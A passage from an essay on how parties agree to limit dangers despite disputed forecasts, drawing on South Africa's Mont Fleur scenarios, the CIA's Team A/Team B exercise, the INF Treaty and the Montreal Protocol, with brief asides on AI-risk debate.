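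Kahane's main rule was that participants should discuss what could happen, not what should happen or what they wanted. People who disagreed about who should own the mines could still discuss whether a scenario was plausible, and could help write one without giving up their positions.

They met for three workshops of three days each and looked ahead to 2002. DNA India's *Flight of the Flamingos* reports that the first round produced 30 stories, which the participants combined into nine. Between meetings, small groups worked out the social, political, economic and international side of each one. By the end of the second meeting they had four stories, which Reos Partners, Kahane's consulting firm, summarizes. The four follow from three questions:

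- Do the two sides negotiate a settlement? If they don't, the result is *Ostrich*, in which the white government hides its head in the sand and continues to rule without representing the country.
- Is the transition quick and decisive? If it isn't, the result is *Lame Duck*, in which a constrained new government tries to please everyone and satisfies nobody.
- Are the new government's economic policies sustainable? If they aren't, the result is *Icarus*, in which a popular government spends far more than it can afford and the economy crashes.
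- If the answer to all three is yes, the result is *Flight of the Flamingos*, in which the country achieves democracy and growth that includes everyone.

Mind Tools notes that the scenarios had little research or quantification behind them, unlike business scenarios. Participants did not say how likely each story was, so the exercise could not show whose forecasts were better. Ehrlich and Simon, by contrast, set a precise test but did not try to build a shared picture.

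The South African conflict was mainly about power and justice, which are matters of values and interests. The scenarios focused instead on how far a new government could reduce, through spending, the inequality that apartheid had left, a causal question that all sides could discuss.

Several conditions made this possible. The government and the opposition had begun to move toward negotiations, and neither could impose its own solution without unacceptable consequences. The exercise was not binding, so participants risked little by taking part. Because the opposition had started the project, the warning about overspending in *Icarus* came partly from its own side. DNA India adds that the participants were tired of the stalemate and wanted change, so the method may work less well among people who are content to wait.

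### Did the stories change economic policy?

One reason to think Mont Fleur influenced policy is that Manuel, who took part in it, became finance minister after the ANC came to power in 1994. In 1996 he presented a plan to cut the budget deficit and attract investment, nearly the opposite of the policies in *Icarus*. He later said that no straight line led from Mont Fleur to the government's policies, but that a fair amount in them could be traced back to it.

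Other explanations also fit the timing. The new government had inherited large debts and needed the confidence of investors, and the rand had fallen sharply in early 1996. An ANC government under that pressure might well have cut the deficit even without the Mont Fleur meetings. No comparable country went through the same transition without the exercise, and much of the testimony in its favor comes from participants or from Kahane, whose firm sells the method. I think the exercise probably had a modest influence on a few important people, but the evidence isn't enough to separate that from the influence of the bond market.

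Even if the stories influenced policy, they may not have been neutral. Reos Partners calls three of them futures to avoid and the fourth a future to work toward, so the exercise ended with a judgment about what should happen, which Kahane's rule had excluded from the discussion. None of the four described a government that spent heavily and succeeded. Unemployment in South Africa remained among the highest in the world, and someone on the left who thinks more public spending would have reduced it could see the omission of that story as the exercise's most important effect.

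## Arms control and the ozone layer

Unlike the participants at Mont Fleur, diplomats can commit their governments. In 1987 they concluded two major treaties while experts still disagreed about the dangers involved. In September, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In December, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The US Senate had never approved an earlier arms treaty, SALT II, partly because of rival forecasts of Soviet strength.

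### Team A and Team B

Every year the US intelligence agencies produced an estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) drafted most of it. In 1964 the CIA's forecasters expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1970, but it had 1,371. In the agency's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the historian Raymond Garthoff blames an assumption that Soviet leaders would stop once they had enough missiles to deter an attack.

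The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of executives, scientists, retired officers and other public figures, thought the agencies were still underestimating the threat. In 1975 it proposed that outsiders study the same secret data. William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The agencies' analysts became Team A. Three outside groups examined air defenses, missile accuracy and Soviet aims. "Team B" now usually means the group on Soviet aims, which the Harvard historian Richard Pipes led.

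The CIA has since released the group's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). The report acknowledges that officials picked the group's members because they took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The group had 12 weeks to do the work.

The two teams disagreed mainly about how to read the evidence. The agencies relied on satellite images and other technical data, while Team B gave more weight to Soviet military writings and political aims. Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans and saw nuclear war as mutual suicide. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, compared the problem to interpreting the purchase of a knife, which means one thing if the buyer is a chef and another if the buyer leads a street gang. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the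 threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

Garthoff compared the group's more specific claims with later records.

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | What later records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | About 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile intercontinental missile | The program would continue apace | None deployed |
| SS-20 medium-range missile | The Soviets could easily convert it to intercontinental range | None converted |
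| Accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19 missiles | High enough to threaten US missile silos | Lower than Team B thought |
| Economic limits on strategic forces | None so far, and unlikely in the foreseeable future | Military spending grew about 2% a year, and weapons purchases barely grew |

Team B's reasoning about submarines shows how a pessimistic forecast can become hard to disprove. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect American missile submarines, but American intelligence agencies had found no working new system. Team B called this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. The failure to find one should have lowered Team B's estimate of that possibility at least a little.

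Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He had helped negotiate SALT I, the first agreement in the series, so he was not a neutral judge, but the bomber and missile counts do not depend on his politics. Team A erred in the same direction. A 1989 CIA review, which Garthoff reprints, found that the agencies had overestimated the pace of Soviet modernization in every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986. In 1975, for example, they expected the Soviets to replace more than 90% of their missiles and bombers within ten years, but the Soviets replaced less than 60%.

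Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the report with an introduction arguing that some of the same analytical faults still distort American assessments. Garthoff partly agrees about mirror-imaging. American analysts failed to see why the Soviets wanted so many medium-range weapons aimed at Europe, because they cared most about weapons that could reach the United States. Team B's criticism of that habit could be right even if its forecasts of Soviet weapons were wrong.

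The exercise was also a poor way to find out who was right. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), considered outside review legitimate and found the two technical panels useful, but thought the choice of members for the third panel had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate eminent opponents. Senator Gary Hart, who wrote separately, called the exercise little more than camouflage for an attempt to force a bleaker estimate. In the eight-week exchange on AI risk, by contrast, both sides had to give probabilities and look for evidence that would change them.

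### The effect on SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed SALT II in June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and later to 2,250. Whether the Soviet Backfire counted as a heavy bomber depended on how far it could fly, and The Space Review describes years of argument about how much fuel it could carry. CIA analysts thought it could fly out about 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles and return without refueling, while most of the other agencies said 2,800. Team B argued that the difference hardly mattered because the Soviets could refuel the bomber in the air.

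The negotiators left the Backfire bomber out of the limits, and Brezhnev promised not to build more than 30 a year. The Soviet Union had just over 20 in 1976, so seven years at that rate would have given it about 230, close to the actual number. To reach the 500 that Team B forecast, it would have needed to build nearly 70 a year.

Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates. Garthoff attributes most of the later changes to new evidence, such as missile tests in 1977 and 1978 that made Soviet missiles look more accurate than they were. Team B probably had a larger effect on public debate, because its conclusions leaked to the press. Several members, including Pipes and the former defense official Paul Nitze, were active in the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against SALT II. In a 1977 paper for the committee, Pipes argued that the Soviet Union was striving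 for global hegemony, a theme he repeated in a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*.

The most influential argument was that a "window of vulnerability" would soon open, when Soviet missiles could destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode, calling Team B's work the intellectual foundation of this idea. The window never opened, and the agencies, which in 1978 had expected the danger by 1980 or 1981, had by the mid-1980s moved their estimate to the early 1990s.

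It is hard to say how much any of this damaged the treaty. SALT II was already in trouble in the Senate when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Carter then asked the Senate to postpone its vote. Both governments still largely kept to the treaty's limits until 1986.

Team B's forecast did not by itself imply opposition to SALT II. Someone who expects a rival to build without restraint has more reason to want a ceiling, if the rival will respect it. Opponents also had to believe that the Soviets would cheat or exploit the treaty's gaps, or that signing would lull Americans into spending too little on defense.

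The earlier SALT limits had also made forecasting easier. According to the CIA's 1989 review, the agencies accurately projected the number of Soviet missile launchers and bombers during the 1970s because the talks had set a ceiling and the agencies assumed Moscow would observe it. Their larger errors were about things the ceiling did not limit, such as how quickly the Soviets would replace old weapons.

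### How the INF Treaty became possible

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate. President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give up all such missiles. Moscow refused, then walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the American missiles began to arrive. Both sides were pessimistic about the future. Garthoff writes that Soviet intelligence had been on an unparalleled alert for a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, and that the alarm peaked in late 1983.

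Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that an agreement on these missiles wait for limits on Reagan's missile-defense program, and by July he had agreed to a worldwide ban that included shorter-range missiles. The treaty prohibited all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

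Inspection had been an obstacle for decades, because Soviet leaders regarded it as spying. In September 1986, in a separate agreement on military exercises in Europe, they accepted foreign inspections on their territory that they had no right to refuse. The INF Treaty went much further:

- Each country listed its missiles and where it kept them, and inspectors from the other side checked the lists.
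- Inspectors watched the destruction of the missiles and confirmed that bases had closed.
- For 13 years, each side could make a set number of short-notice visits, starting at 20 a year.
- Inspectors were stationed permanently outside one missile factory in each country.

The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made an intercontinental missile whose first stage resembled that of the SS-20. Inspectors could measure the containers leaving the plant and eventually X-ray them. Team B had warned of a similar problem in 1976, that the Soviets could hide intercontinental missiles among their SS-20s. A total ban also made cheating easier to recognize, because any missile found was a violation, while under a ceiling inspectors would have had to count them all. Proposals to slow AI that cite arms control would need to limit something as easy to recognize as a missile.

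American forecasts had not changed before the treaty was signed. In a National Intelligence Estimate of November 1987, weeks before the signing, U.S. intelligence agencies wrote that Gorbachev "adheres to traditional objectives", including the expansion of Soviet influence. The CIA's deputy director, Robert Gates, warned in a memorandum that month of a long struggle ahead. On December 1, 1988, a year after the treaty, the agencies still saw no convincing evidence of basic change in how the Soviets planned to fight a nuclear war. Six days later, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and pull six tank divisions out of Eastern Europe.

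At least one important Soviet forecast had changed. CIA analysts concluded in June 1988 that Soviet leaders had come to believe they could not win a nuclear war in any meaningful way. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev later recalled that Gorbachev did not expect anyone to attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. American officials who distrusted Gorbachev could still sign the INF Treaty, because Moscow was giving up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and inspectors would check that it did.

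Historians disagree about what brought Gorbachev to that point. John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Cold War* (2005), gives Reagan's pressure much of the credit. Thomas Risse-Kappen, in a 1991 article on the lessons of the treaty, argued that Western firmness could not explain the outcome without the change in Soviet thinking. The sequence of events fits a combination of the two. The American missiles gave Moscow something to bargain for, but the Soviets walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived in 1983, and they reached an agreement only under a new leader.

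The treaty lasted until 2019. The inspections had ended in 2001, and from 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied.

### Ozone estimates that rose and fell

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom and can react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. Less ozone means more ultraviolet light at ground level and more skin cancer.

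The US National Academy of Sciences estimated several times how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant. Its estimate was about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The estimates changed mostly because laboratories measured the chemical reactions more accurately. A government that followed these estimates would have become more alarmed and then less, and by 1984 it could reasonably have thought the problem was fading.

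In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which promised cooperation on research but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. No model had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine, others shifting winds or the solar cycle. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates left the ozone hole out of the talks because nobody knew its cause. Research aircraft were still flying over Antarctica to test the theories when the delegates signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987.

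Most experts accepted that rapid growth in CFC use would destroy a good deal of ozone, but they did not agree on how much or how soon. A large international assessment published in 1986 had set out their shared understanding of the chemistry. In April 1987, modelers meeting in Würzburg, West Germany, compared their models' results for the same emission scenarios, and the results agreed reasonably well.

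### The Montreal Protocol, step by step

The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 and wanted cuts of up to 95%. The European Community wanted only a cap on production capacity, which would have let its producers keep growing by using their spare capacity. The protocol was a compromise with five main parts.

1. **Modest first cuts.** Countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. They would freeze halons, the related chemicals in fire extinguishers, from 1992.
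2. **Flexibility.** The limits applied to a total weighted by the harm each chemical does. A country that used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (weight 1) and 100 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) had a total of 180. To cut 20%, or 36, it could give up 36 tonnes of the first or 45 of the second, whichever was cheaper.
3. **Scheduled reviews.** Expert panels would reassess the science, technology and economics at least every four years, starting in 1990. A two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of consumption could then tighten the existing limits for everyone, without a new round of ratification.
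4. **Trade rules.** Members would stop buying the controlled chemicals from countries that stayed out, and later products that contained them. Each new member therefore made staying out more expensive.
5. **Time for poorer countries.** Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay the cuts by ten years.

China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first, partly because they wanted help paying for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. In London in 1990, members created a fund of $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

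DuPont, the largest CFC producer, changed its position in two stages. In 1975 it had advertised that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard, but around 1980 it cut back its search for substitutes. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits, but on March 4, 1988, its chief executive told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On March 15 a NASA-led panel reported that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone had also declined over the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

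Critics have argued that DuPont changed sides because it expected to sell more profitable substitutes. That may help explain why it backed international limits in 1986, when a global rule would also have protected it from American rules that its foreign competitors could ignore. But the timing of its decision in March 1988 to stop making CFCs is strong evidence that the science mattered, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

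### What separated the two cases

Limiting CFCs by mistake would have been less dangerous than limiting weapons by mistake. If the ozone theory had been wrong, countries would have spent some money on new refrigerants and could have relaxed the limits. A government that limited its weapons because it had misjudged the Soviet Union might not have had a chance to correct the error. Halving CFC use was also fairly cheap, especially in aerosols, where other propellants already existed.

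Verification mattered more for weapons, because a secret advantage could be decisive. The Montreal Protocol relied on countries to report their own production and trade, which worked reasonably well because fairly few companies made CFCs, and they made them in large plants. Atmospheric measurements provide a further check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising when they should have been falling, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China.

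The number of producers explains less about which agreements succeeded than it might seem to. Two governments controlled nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and they never ratified SALT II but did ratify the INF Treaty. The United States and the European Community made roughly three-quarters of the world's CFCs, so a deal between them covered most of the problem, and the trade rules dealt with newcomers.

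There was little trust in either case. Some Europeans suspected that DuPont had secret CFC substitutes and was using the ozone scare to gain a commercial advantage. They could sign the protocol without resolving that suspicion, much as inspections allowed Reagan's officials to sign an arms treaty without trusting Gorbachev.

Waiting for evidence was also more useful in the ozone dispute than in the arms dispute, because scientists could measure chlorine over Antarctica, and did so within weeks of the signing. But CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for about a century, so every year of delay added damage that nobody could remove. The review clause let governments begin before the evidence arrived and use it when it did. On arms control, Garthoff notes that no intelligence could ever settle whether Soviet leaders believed they could achieve meaningful superiority, so waiting for Team A and Team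 B to agree would probably have been futile.

### Whether agreement needs a shared forecast

Governments can agree to limit a danger without first agreeing about the danger itself. The INF Treaty is a clear example on the American side. The Montreal Protocol is a partial example, because governments agreed on the chemistry but not on how much ozone would be lost.

Figures from the US Environmental Protection Agency show why the estimate mattered so little. Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the agency put the protocol's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion and its costs at $21 billion. By those figures, the protocol was worth signing for anyone who thought the theory had more than a 0.6% chance of being right ($21 billion / $3,575 billion). The benefits are debatable because they include cancer deaths avoided far into the future, but if they were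 ten times smaller, the threshold would still be only about 6%. The agency also estimated that the cuts would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits for the same cost even if no other country made them. A country facing such figures does best to make the cuts regardless of what its rivals do.

The common assumption that coordination requires a shared forecast fits the later, stronger ozone agreement better than the first one. In 1990, after the cause of the ozone hole was clear, countries promised to phase out CFCs completely. This suggests that a shared forecast is needed more for expensive commitments than for cheap early ones.

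Accounts differ on how much the experts already agreed in 1987. Peter Haas, a political scientist, credited a network of scientists and officials who held similar views and had access to several governments. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), argued that both sides used the same findings, and that the ozone hole made precaution persuasive even though the delegates had formally set the hole aside. Benedick, who was at the negotiations, gives the hole a much smaller role. The delegates knew about it, so a rule against discussing it is weak evidence that it had no influence.

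Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), puts more weight on official scientific assessments than on individual discoveries. He also stresses the panels of industry engineers that met after 1987. As they worked on substitutes, they found companies could replace CFCs faster than anyone had predicted. Few companies had much reason to look for substitutes until governments agreed to the first cuts.
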